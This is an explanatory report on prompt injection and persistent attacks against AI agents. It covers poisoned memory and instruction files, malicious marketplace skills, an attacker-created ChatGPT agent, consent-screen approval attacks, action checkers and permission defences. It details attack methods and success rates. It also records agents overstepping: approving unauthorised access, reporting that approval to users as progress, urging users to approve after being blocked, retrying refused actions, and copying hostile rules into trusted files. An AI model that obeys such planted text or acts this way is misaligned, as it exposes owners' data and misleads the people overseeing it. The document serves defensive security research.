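Anthropic has published unusually detailed results on prompt injection. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reports from Anthropic's 319-page document on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time in June 2026, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. These attacks change in response to how the model behaves. Anthropic also says Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

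Later models appear to have kept or extended these gains:

- In July, Anthropic found that resistance to prompt injection was the largest agent-safety improvement in Opus 5 over Opus 4.8, across coding, computer use and browsing.
- *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September models, notes another improvement against injections in outside content.
- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, also from September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the document. It adds that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

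Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), includes a section on prompt injection. The trend is good, but a figure like 0.41% can be read in two ways. The tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, a persistent attacker would succeed in about one scenario in 240. If it is the success rate of a single attempt, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

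A more serious problem with testing against a fixed list of attacks is that real attackers don't have to choose from it at random. If a filter stops 98 of 100 attacks, the measured attack success rate is 2%, but an attacker who finds out which two work has no reason to use the others. The developer may also have used similar attacks to train the model or adjust the filter, which would improve the score on the list without doing as much to stop new attacks. For this reason, Willison considers 99% a failing grade in security.

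Adaptive tests are better, and Anthropic also uses outside testers and a live bug bounty. The results still depend on the testers' time and skill. They can show that a model is harder to attack than its predecessor, but they can't establish a maximum success rate for attackers with more time. They can also overstate the risk to most owners, whose agents will rarely meet a determined attacker.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that developers still have work to do on prompt injection, and that companies deploying agents can add sandboxes and other controls outside the model. Those controls are especially useful when they remove one of Willison's three conditions. For instance, an agent that answers customers' emails has to read untrusted messages and may need the order history. If it can only save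 drafts for an employee to send, and has no browser or other way to send data out, a hostile email can still produce a bad draft, but the order history can't get out unless an employee sends it.

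## Memory files and add-ons: attacks that outlast a session

A hostile web page can usually mislead an agent only while the page is in the agent's conversation. But if the agent copies the page's instruction into its notes, it may load that instruction again in a later session. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the difference in web security between attacks that work only when a victim opens a particular link and attacks that are stored in a site's database and reach every later visitor.

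### What an agent loads when it starts

OpenClaw keeps three kinds of material between sessions, according to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026):

| Kind | Files | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The skills folder | Instructions for particular tasks, and scripts that carry them out |
| Identity | SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md, AGENTS.md | The agent's persona and values, a profile of the owner, operating rules |
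| Knowledge | MEMORY.md | Facts the agent has learned, and the owner's preferences and habits |

Similarly, the coding agent Claude Code automatically loads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and OpenAI's Codex loads AGENTS.md. These files often point to others, such as notes on past decisions, which the agent reads only if it follows the pointer. A downloaded software project can include its own AGENTS.md, so the agent's standing instructions may come from a stranger.

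Text in these files carries more weight than text on a web page because the owner normally wrote it or let the agent write it. A supplier recommendation on a web page may just be advertising, but in a file of the owner's preferences it looks like a decision the owner has already made. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a harness may also put these files in the system prompt, the block of standing instructions that a model treats as authoritative.

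Skills add another risk because their scripts can run directly on the owner's computer without the model inspecting them, whereas a model reads a memory file before acting on it.

### How stored text loses its origin

Suppose a fraudster emails an agent's owner to say that a supplier has changed its bank account. The agent saves the new account number in its notes on the supplier. A month later the owner asks it to pay an invoice, and the harness loads the notes but not the email. The agent finds the account number in its own files, with no sign that a stranger supplied it. The email contained no instruction to the agent, so a filter that looks for instructions would probably have let it through.

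An agent with a large memory can't load everything, so it searches for entries related to the task. *The Price of Safety* (2026) notes that this search ranks entries by similarity without checking whether they are trustworthy, so a convincing false entry can rank as high as a real one. Summaries make the problem worse when they keep a claim but leave out who made it.

Some poisoned entries look harmless by themselves. *MemPoison* (2026) finds that harm may appear only when the agent retrieves several entries together, or when a particular task makes one of them relevant. Checking each entry as the agent saves it will miss these cases.

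### The Bad Memory experiments

Gadgil and colleagues assumed that an attacker had already changed one file in the agent's workspace, and tested what the agent did next. The attacker had no control over the model, the harness or the user's requests. Hostile text could get into the file through an earlier prompt injection or a flaw in other software. Users could also put it there themselves, since many people copy one another's agent set-ups from public sites. Researchers at Cisco had already used a malicious software package to change Claude Code's memory files for every project, and the changes survived a restart. Anthropic fixed that flaw.

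The workspace belonged to a fictional software engineer called Jordan Kim. It had one folder for coding and another for personal matters such as finance. It also held standing instructions, notes on Jordan's preferences and a small software library. The researchers tested Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Jordan's requests were innocent, such as adding an algorithm to the library or asking for advice on everyday spending.

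The researchers planted rules with three different goals. One would expose Jordan's private SSH key, a file that works like a password for other computers. The second had the agent install an outdated package with known security flaws, and the third had it recommend a particular credit card. They ran each test ten times, and also ran sequences of three sessions to see whether the planted rule was still in the agent's files at the end.

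| Model | Private key: attack success rate | Private key: rule remained | Outdated package: attack success rate | Outdated package: rule remained | Credit card: attack success rate | Credit card: rule remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 60% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 20% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

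Each rule was in a different file, so the table can't show which goal is easiest for an attacker. The stronger models did well when the harm was obvious. Neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 exposed the key, but both usually installed the package, which looked like routine set-up work. Opus refused once, after noticing that the version had known flaws.

GPT-5.2's 0% for the package is misleading. The model accepted the instruction but told the user to run the command instead of running it itself. It also moved the instruction into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace.

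Several things reduced the success rates:

- **A conflicting rule.** Jordan's files said that financial advice should not favour any brand. Opus cited this rule when it identified the credit card instruction as a probable attack.
- **An earlier, more obvious attack.** When the package rule came first, Opus installed the package in 70% of trials and GPT-5.5 in 50%. After a session with the private key rule, neither installed it. The researchers suggest that the first attack made the models more suspicious, but GPT-5.5 still recommended the credit card 90% of the time after seeing the key rule.
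- **Deletion.** The Codex models usually removed the private key rule and wrote a security rule to replace it.

Opus rarely deleted anything. It refused to expose the key but left the rule in the file every time, and in the credit card case it asked Jordan whether to remove the lines. Asking respects the owner's control over the files, and an agent that deletes rules on suspicion may delete one the owner wanted. But the hostile rule is still there for the next session, when a user close to a usage limit may switch to a cheaper, weaker model.

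The agent's own earlier work could also make an attack more effective. In the three-session tests, Haiku exposed the key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of last ones. By then the project contained a file with the hostile code, so adding more of it seemed normal. The rate at which Haiku installed the package fell from 80% to 10%, but only because the package was already installed.

Each test had ten trials, so even a 0% result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 26% at the 95% confidence level. The researchers recommend safeguards but didn't test any. In early experiments, they couldn't reliably get agents to copy hostile outside text into the agents' own files. This is fairly reassuring, because Jordan's instructions told the agent to save anything useful without asking.

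### Where planted text has most effect

A software project may contain hundreds of files, and an agent may never open the one with the hostile text. Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues measured how much the text's location matters in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026). They put a test instruction into open-source projects and asked an agent to explain the code. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

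The researchers calculated the attack success rate as R × C, where R is the share of sessions in which the agent opened the file, and C is the share of those in which it obeyed the instruction. Some conditions changed the success rate by a factor of two or more, while others had less effect or none:

- Attacks succeeded 44% of the time in the least modular projects and 27% in the most modular ones, where the code has clearly separated parts. The agent opened the file nearly as often in both but obeyed less often in modular projects.
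- The success rate was 38% two folder levels down, where most of the main code is, and 8.5% four levels down. The agent opened fewer of the deeper files.
- A plain instruction worked better near the start of a file than near the end. The agent obeyed 8% of the instructions it reached at the start and 2% at the end.
- A standing instruction not to run scripts found in the project cut the success rate from 26% to 10%. Putting "prompt injection testing" in the folder's name made no significant difference.

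The agent gives the protective instruction the same authority that makes a poisoned AGENTS.md dangerous. But many projects include set-up scripts that the user wants the agent to run, and the instruction could block them.

The differences within each test are more informative than the rates, because an instruction at the start of a project's introductory file worked in a quarter or more of sessions in some tests but in fewer than a tenth in the test of position. The study also used only one model and one short request, whereas a persistent agent that works on the same project for months will eventually open many of the deeper files.

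### Skills as a software supply

People often install skills that strangers wrote, much as programmers install packages from public registries. OpenClaw's marketplace for skills is ClawHub. A skill can use whatever access the agent has.

Chang, Narajala and Habler, who work on AI security at Cisco, tested OpenClaw with a third-party skill called "What Would Elon Do?" Their scanner found nine security problems, including two critical and five high-severity ones. The skill made the agent send data to a server its author controlled, without the user's knowledge. It also instructed the agent to bypass its safety guidelines so that the agent wouldn't ask the user first. Someone had artificially pushed the skill to the top of the marketplace's rankings, so a user who chose the most popular skill as a precaution would have installed it.

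Published counts of dangerous skills vary widely because they measure different things:

| Who counted | What they found |
|---|---|
| Bitdefender | About 17% of the skills it analysed from OpenClaw's first weeks were malicious |
| Koi Security | 341 malicious skills on ClawHub |
| Snyk | 76 malicious payloads in a study of 3,984 skills |
| Snyk | 283 of 3,984 skills had critical flaws that exposed credentials |
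| Researchers whom Cisco cites | 26% of 31,000 skills had at least one vulnerability |

Articles about malicious skills often cite the 26% figure, but it covers vulnerable skills, which honest authors may have written carelessly. TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills* reports Snyk's count of 283, which also includes skills that expose passwords by mistake.

In February 2026, ClawHub began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. Verma (2026), in *OpenClaw Turns to VirusTotal After Malicious Skills Expose Agent Security Gaps*, explains that VirusTotal checks its database for each skill and examines any it doesn't recognise. ClawHub automatically approves skills that VirusTotal marks as safe and adds warnings to suspicious ones. Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*, adds that OpenClaw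 uploads the whole skill so that an AI can assess its behaviour as well as compare it with known malware. OpenClaw's maintainers warned that scanning was "not a silver bullet".

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked between February and May. Two installed programs that steal data from Macs, and another evaded the scanners. The remaining two used the agent to make money. One posed as a financial adviser and sent users to products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in a scheme that favoured its operator.

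The publisher of the financial skill could change its recommendations after people had installed it, so even a perfect scan at upload would have missed later changes. ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. In June it announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills. NVIDIA will also describe what each skill does.

Uninstalling a malicious skill doesn't always end the attack. Some early ones set up scheduled jobs that kept running after the owner removed the skill. Gadgil and colleagues report that Snyk also found skills that altered OpenClaw's persona and memory files. An owner who removes such a skill also has to check those files for changes it made.

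### An agent that a link could create

An attacker may be able to create a new agent instead of changing an existing one. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) describes a flaw in the tool that companies use to build shared agents in ChatGPT. If an employee clicked a malicious link, the tool could create an agent that the attacker controlled. The agent had access to the email, calendar, files and chat services that the employee had already connected, and its approval prompts were off. It could run on a schedule, so closing the page wouldn't have stopped it.

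Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, showed in tests that such an agent could collect files and credentials, impersonate the employee and send phishing messages to colleagues. Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, OpenAI fixed it within four days, and Zenity published its findings on 23 July. An employee who had never built an agent would have had little reason to look for one, so companies need their own list of the agents running under their employees' accounts.

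### What the automated tests measure

Hand-written security tests go out of date quickly. In two earlier test collections, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, at most 1% of attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded. When Li and colleagues had a model generate new attacks on OpenClaw, more than 60% of the attempts to poison the agent's files succeeded with the same two models.

Yao, Liu and colleagues also generated attacks automatically in *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026). Each of their 42 cases combines an ordinary request with a hostile file, memory entry or skill. They scored nine models from 0 to 1 on how far the attack succeeded and how well the agent did the user's task. Qwen3.5-Plus averaged 0.89 for the attacks and 0.95 for the tasks, so it usually did both the user's task and what the attacker wanted. In one case, a skill for checking writing style gave sensible feedback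 but also hid secret keys in its report, where the user would not have seen them.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attacks best, with an average attack score of 0.38, but it averaged only 0.61 on the tasks, so some of its apparent safety may have come from not finishing the work. The comparison is also a little unfair to Qwen, because the researchers developed the attacks against that model. The scores depend on the judge too. For attacks that used encoded text, a model acting as judge gave an average score of 0.63, while a simple checking program gave 0.83.

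Li and colleagues tested seven harnesses. They measured separately whether outside content could poison an agent's files and whether already poisoned files led to harm. The table shows each harness's average across the models they tried with it, though Codex was tested only with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code only with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Harness | Poisoning the files: attack success rate | Poisoning the files: user's tasks completed | Acting on poisoned files: attack success rate | Acting on poisoned files: user's tasks completed |
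|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 66% | 79% | 69% | 73% |
| Nanobot | 64% | 80% | 74% | 76% |
| NemoClaw | 56% | 74% | 51% | 54% |
| ZeroClaw | 26% | 72% | 36% | 61% |
| SeClaw | 13% | 53% | 11% | 50% |
| Codex | 65% | 62% | 65% | 82% |
| Claude Code | 27% | 57% | 22% | 50% |

These rates seem to contradict the failed attempts in *Bad Memory* to make agents poison their own files. Much of the difference is probably because Li and colleagues kept only attacks that had already worked on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Before this selection, about 20% of attempts to poison files and 46% of attacks that started from a poisoned file had succeeded. The table therefore shows how well agents resist attacks that are known to work, and the risk from an average hostile email is lower.

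SOUL.md, which describes the agent's persona, was the easiest file to poison, while a poisoned AGENTS.md was the most likely to cause harm. Developers should protect the persona file as carefully as the operating rules, even though it may seem decorative. Skills were the hardest to plant in almost every harness, because the agent had to find and install a whole package.

Neither set of tests shows much about what happens over months of use. Li and colleagues tested the two stages in separate cases, so their results don't show whether hostile text still works after an agent has saved it in its own words. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of threats and defences, describes other slow problems. A false entry can stay dormant in a memory database until a related task retrieves it, and old or incorrect context can gradually pull a long job away from its goal.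 A test that lasts one session, or even three, will catch few of these problems.

### What the countermeasures cost

The easiest defence is to screen text before the agent saves it, but this works badly against false statements because a screen can't easily distinguish a false account number from a real one. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a screening system blocked none of 360 poisoned memories in an attack that used false statements. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against prompt injection cover memory poisoning only partly.

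Recording where each memory came from is more promising. *Forget to Improve* (2026) tested this with small models that run on a user's own device. When the agent took origin into account, the success rate of injections fell from about 80% to zero, even with 15 poisoned entries in memory. Some attacks succeeded again when the attacker could forge the origin, so the harness has to record the origin where outside text can't change it.

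The drawback depends on how the agent uses the record. *Utility Under Attack* found that when an agent simply ranked trusted memories first, an untrusted memory could not outrank a trusted one that was even moderately similar. Suppose a launch manager's old note gives the launch date as the 14th, and a colleague has since written that it moved to the 21st. The manager's agent will keep using the wrong date if it always prefers its owner's note.

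*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a better compromise. The system keeps a record of each memory's origin, separate from the memory's text, and checks that record before the agent takes a risky action. The agent can still use the colleague's message as information, but the message can't authorise a payment, however the agent has reworded it. The owner would have to confirm some legitimate actions that began with someone else's message.

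Gadgil and colleagues recommend that people review changes to the most important files, and that ordinary notes never override safety rules. Reviewing every change would be tedious, which is why Jordan's fictional instructions forbid the agent to ask about routine updates. Reviewing only the files that load automatically would take much less time, because an agent may add notes every day but have little reason to change its operating rules. The unreviewed notes could still contain false facts.

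Safer harnesses can help too, though some complete fewer of the user's tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempts to poison files succeeded 62% of the time in OpenClaw and 19% in ZeroClaw, while both completed about three-quarters of the tasks. SeClaw reduced the attack success rate to 6% but completed only half the tasks. ZeroClaw was also safer than OpenClaw when the files were already poisoned, but it completed 64% of the tasks, compared with OpenClaw's 81%. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, 63% of poisoning attempts still succeeded in ZeroClaw. All these tasks included an attack, so the results don't show how much each harness would reduce task completion in ordinary use.

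Unit 42 recommends verifying a skill's publisher, reading its source files line by line and checking that it contacts only the services in its documentation. A company can do this for a short list of approved skills, but its employees then lose access to the rest of the marketplace. Few individuals have the time or expertise to do it. A digital signature would be easier to check. It can confirm who published a skill and that nobody has altered it since, but a dishonest publisher can sign a malicious skill. Keeping a skill at a reviewed version prevents unexpected changes to its files, but it also delays security updates and doesn't control what the skill downloads while running.

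If an owner suspects that an agent's files contain hostile text, the surest remedy is to restore a clean copy of them. Restarting the agent's computer may not be enough. In Claude Cowork, for example, a restart wipes the session disk, but hostile text in an instruction file would survive if the file is in one of the user's approved folders. The clean copy has to replace the memory files, standing instructions, skills and scheduled jobs together, since any of them could bring the attack back. The owner loses everything the agent has learned since that copy was made, which may be months of notes if nobody knows when the hostile text arrived.

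## Permissions and approvals before an action

Hostile text in a memory file or on a web page does little harm until the agent acts on it, and most products check at least some actions before they happen. Suppose the launch agent proposes to email the launch schedule to an address outside the company. The address may belong to the agency that runs the press briefing, or an attacker may have typed it into a shared document. Either way, the harness receives the same kind of tool call, with a recipient and an attachment.

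### Four checks on one email

The agent can send the email only if it has a tool for doing so. If the manager connected the mailbox for reading only, any attempt to send the email will fail. An agent with a browser could still upload the schedule to a file-sharing site, and Sheasha writes that Muse can build its own connectors, so a list of installed tools may not show everything an agent can do.

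A rule may then block the call or require approval. Ordinary software checks the call against a list, such as one of permitted email domains, and the model can't override the result. But a rule covers only the cases its author anticipated. The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), whose authors include researchers at Google and NVIDIA, describes a case in which Claude Code asked for approval before many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but not before one network-testing command. An instruction hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and leak them with that command.

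An action checker, usually a second model, can judge calls that no rule covers. For example, it might flag an attempt to send out a schedule that the agent was only asked to keep current. The harness can also show the manager an approval prompt and wait for an answer.

| Check | What decides | How the model can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tool available? | The connections the owner has set up | By using another tool, or by building one if the product allows it |
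| Does a rule allow the call? | Software that compares the call with a list | By choosing a different action with the same effect |
| Does the action checker object? | A second model | Through any of its text that the checker reads, including the call itself |
| Does a person approve? | The owner | Through its explanation of the action, and by asking so often that the owner stops reading |

Few actions go through all four checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without the reviewer, users would have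 faced 720 approval prompts.

### The controls in Dots and Muse

OpenAI describes controls for Dots at each of these points. A dot that looks for ways to help without being asked has read-only tools, so it could find the agency's address but not email the schedule. This is a good default, though even requesting a web page can leak data.

Keverenge reports that Custom Rules let owners block particular actions or require approval for them. The manager could use one to require approval for any email to an outside address. If a model enforces the rule, it has to classify the agency as an outsider or not, whereas software would only compare the recipient with a list.

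OpenAI also lists a separate check before dots act. Owners always change passwords themselves, and some other tasks need approval at the last step. In one OpenAI demonstration, a dot suggests two dinners to an owner who is working late, prepares an order for the owner's choice, and waits for approval before placing it.

ChatGPT has permission settings for individual apps too. With "Always ask", it asks before reading or changing anything in the app, while "Allow read actions" lets it read without asking. OpenAI says these settings don't change the access that the app's provider has granted. If the manager's mail provider lets ChatGPT send email, only ChatGPT's own checks can stop the schedule from going out.

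Muse's main check is Sentinel. Every interaction between the agent and the outside world goes through it, and the agent can't override it. Sentinel would therefore check the email whether Muse sent it through Meta's mail connector, a connector Muse had built itself or a browser. This suits an agent that can make its own tools, because Meta doesn't have to predict each one.

These are the companies' own descriptions, and outside evidence about Muse is less favorable. In a laboratory attack, NebuSec copied private conversations out of Muse. Either the transfer bypassed Sentinel or Sentinel allowed it. Sheasha expects the safety systems to make Muse's mistakes rarer and much less damaging, but doesn't promise perfection.

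### How an action checker decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an action checker that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because an agent might give a persuasive but false reason for an action, such as that the user had already agreed to it. Anthropic also removes tool results because injected text would appear there.

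For the launch email, this checker would receive the manager's instruction and the proposed email but not the document that supplied the address. If the manager had asked only for an up-to-date schedule, the checker should block the email regardless of who wrote the address. But if the manager had asked the agent to send the schedule to "the agency", the checker couldn't determine whether the address came from the agency or from an attacker. Anthropic accepts this limitation because withholding such documents makes the checker harder to mislead.

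The checker works in two passes. A quick yes-or-no pass leans towards blocking, and a slower pass reasons about whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick pass wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the slower pass reduced that to 0.4%. However, the slower pass also raised the share of dangerous actions that the checker missed, from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate for the full checker could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The full checker also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

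In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Better detection of dangerous commands won't fix this, because the error lies in interpreting what the user meant.

When the checker blocks an action, it returns the reason and the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to decide. If no person is available, the harness ends the run. A persistent agent that works overnight would need a way to save the question for a person to answer in the morning.

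Helper agents need extra checks because their instructions come from the lead agent but look to the checker like the user's own request. So Anthropic checks each job when the lead agent hands it over, while it can still be compared with what the user asked for. The checker also reviews the helper's actions before the results go back to the lead agent, in case the helper read something hostile.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports newer tests, including one in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The checker's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, and it improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode, while 5.83%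 of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex with OpenAI's automated reviewer.

The Trajectory Labs result is better evidence that Anthropic's models resist attacks than that its checker stops them. Without a checker, attacks on the same generation of Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, leaving very few successful attacks for the checker to prevent. OpenAI's reviewer reduced the attack success rate against Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer after these tests.

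### How carefully people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many people click through without reading. The figure is weak evidence of this by itself, because most of the actions are fine. Even OpenAI's automated reviewer, which can't approve actions out of boredom, approves about 99% of those it reviews.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

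Human review would have added little to the checker. The checker blocked 937 commands, and the testers refused only six that it had allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%.

The experiment probably somewhat understates how well people perform. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no files of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product. Still, only a very large difference in motivation would close a gap between 14% and 89%.

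People do read some requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They can usually judge whether a plan is the right way to do the job, and they have to do so once rather than dozens of times. The manager will probably give more thought to one question about sending the schedule outside the company than to the last of 40 prompts about opening files.

Frequent permission prompts also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts bypassed, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex users, frustrated by the prompts, switch to Full Access, where the environment enforces no rules. Anthropic made the automated checker the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and in October announced the same change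 for most of its other apps.

Personal agents also ask for permission often, as Voorhees's dot did for each new tool and Cowork does for each new folder. Owners can understand "May I use your calendar?" more easily than a line of code, so they may give better answers to these prompts. But permission to use a calendar lasts much longer than approval of one command. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes this problem in coding agents, which can keep a temporary permission after the reason for it has ended. Its proposed system, PORTICO, hides expired permissions from the agent and rejects any later attempt to use them. If the manager approves one email to the agency, that approval should end once the email is sent.

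The manager also needs to see the real recipient and attachment, and the agent's summary is a poor source for them. *Where the check lives* (2026), a blog post by an AI agent called Foma, describes how Apple handles a similar problem with microphones. Before audio leaves a protected part of the device, the display hardware checks that the recording indicator is visible on the screen, so compromised software can't pass the check by falsely reporting that it showed one. Few agents have a check this strict, and an agent that can operate a screen may be able to click the approval button itself.

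### When the agent gives the approval

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, June 2026) tested agents in a signed-in browser by asking them to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. In the attack, the page included a two-sentence note claiming that the work couldn't proceed until somebody cleared an access review. The note linked to a consent screen where an outside program was requesting access to the user's account, although the user had asked only for a summary.

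Hossen tested a second kind of permission, in which the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The attacker's note supplied an outside address that would receive the account's future billing events. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5.

| Condition | Runs in which the unauthorised action went through |
|---|---|
| Attack, no defence | 73 of 73 |
| Attack, with an instruction to trust only the user's task (Haiku, consent screen) | 7 of 10 |
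| Attack, with a check at the service | 0 of 70 |
| Harmless note in place of the attack | 0 of 92 |

The consent screen gave no protection, even though it displayed a code containing the word "privileged". Asking the reader to review the request before approval made no difference. The agents then usually reported the approval to the user as progress on the task.

The warning instruction looked much more effective on another version of the pages, where only one attack in ten succeeded. Those pages used the standard vocabulary of consent screens and marked the note as untrusted in the page's code. Real attackers are unlikely to label their text this way, so developers who test a warning on pages like these may badly overestimate how well it works.

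The service checked each request against a list of what the user's task had authorised. Hossen fixed the list before the agent opened any page, so nothing on a page could change it. The agents still tried to approve the access in all 70 runs, and many tried again after a refusal. The service rejected every one of these attempts and let through all 73 requests that users had asked for by name.

The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the list for these tasks was empty and the service could only refuse. Writing the list is harder. Hossen either wrote it by hand or used a program that recognised two fixed forms of request, but ordinary users phrase things in many more ways. The service also needs a way to recognise agents, and it must receive the list by a route that web pages the agent visits can't alter. Delegation tokens that identify both the agent and its user could help.

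The attack's success rate also depends on the wording. When Hossen put a less direct note in small print on the pages with standard consent wording, Haiku gave approval in four of ten runs and an older OpenAI model in none. The test site never required the password again before approval, though some real services would.

Blocking the agent didn't remove the attack entirely. In 49 of the 53 blocked attacks on the consent screen, the agent's final answer recommended that the user approve the access. A user who follows that advice gives the attacker the same access, and the service will accept the approval as a genuine decision by the account holder. When a service refuses an agent's request, it should therefore tell the user directly rather than rely on the agent to explain.

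### Checks that every action must pass

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. It complements least privilege, which for the launch agent would mean permission to email the agency and nobody else outside the company. Complete mediation would extend the same check to browser uploads and calendar invitations with attachments. *Where the check lives* concludes that the checker can't be a party to the dispute, which rules out relying on the model to police itself.

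Under Meta's Rule of Two, an agent also needs supervision if it combines three properties. The launch agent has all three, since it reads documents that other people can edit, holds a confidential schedule and can send external email. The manager could remove one by limiting the agent to internal email. Otherwise the rule requires supervision, and the experiment with planted commands suggests that an approval prompt may provide very little.

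CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, tries to stop untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. According to *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026), it uses two models and a special interpreter to separate control flow (the order of steps) from data flow (the information passed between them). In the launch example, one model would plan the steps from the manager's request alone: find the agency's address, attach the schedule and send the email. The other would read the documents and return the address, but could not add steps. An attacker could still plant a false address, so the interpreter would also need to check whether an address from that source may receive a confidential file.

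### CapScope

Bouras and colleagues built CapScope, a system for coding agents. It gives each agent a set of capabilities, which are permissions to take particular actions on particular things, such as editing files in one folder. The harness stores these permissions where the model can't change them.

1. Before any agent opens a file, a model reads the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the job will need.
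2. Ordinary software turns this prediction into a fixed upper limit for the whole job.
3. When the lead agent delegates a part, it requests permissions for the helper. The software drops any that exceed the limit.
4. The software compares every tool call with the permissions of the agent that made it.

The last two steps matter because different parts of a job need different permissions. For example, when fixing a bug, one helper runs the tests and another edits the code. If an attacker plants an instruction in the test results, the helper that reads it has no permission to edit anything.

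Bouras and colleagues compared CapScope with three other arrangements on five small programming repairs. They hid an attacker's instruction in one of five places, including the test output and the AGENTS.md file, and ran 75 trials of each arrangement with the model qwen3.5-flash.

| Arrangement | Attacks that took effect | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
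| Denylist of familiar dangers | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy fitted to the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The denylist blocked sensitive files and obviously destructive commands, but it didn't help here because the attacker asked for ordinary-looking changes to the project. The shared policy is a fairer comparison. It also came from the user's request before any agent had read the hostile text, but it had to give every helper all the permissions needed for the job.

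CapScope didn't improve the model's judgment. The agents still proposed the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs, and more than once in 27 of those. These repeated attempts explain part of the extra time. Five runs also reached the 15-minute limit, which raised the average time; the median was 208 seconds. Bouras and colleagues had turned off human approval, so nobody could end the attempts by refusing the action.

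All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md. The lead agent normally reads that file before it delegates, so hostile text there can influence which permissions it requests for a helper. This is another reason to protect an agent's standing instructions more carefully than its other files.

CapScope also doesn't keep information secret. An agent that is allowed to read one file and write to another can copy the contents of the first into the second, and a permitted command can run hostile code from the project. In the launch example, CapScope could deny email access to the helper that reads shared documents. But if that helper passes a false address to the helper that sends the email, every call may still be within its permissions.

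### Firm limits and open-ended work

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Its main reason is that persistent attackers have kept finding ways past defences inside the model, first in image recognition and then in language models. Training and filters can reduce the number of attacks, but the system's security shouldn't depend on them. Limits imposed from outside the model would also contain an agent that causes harm by mistake.

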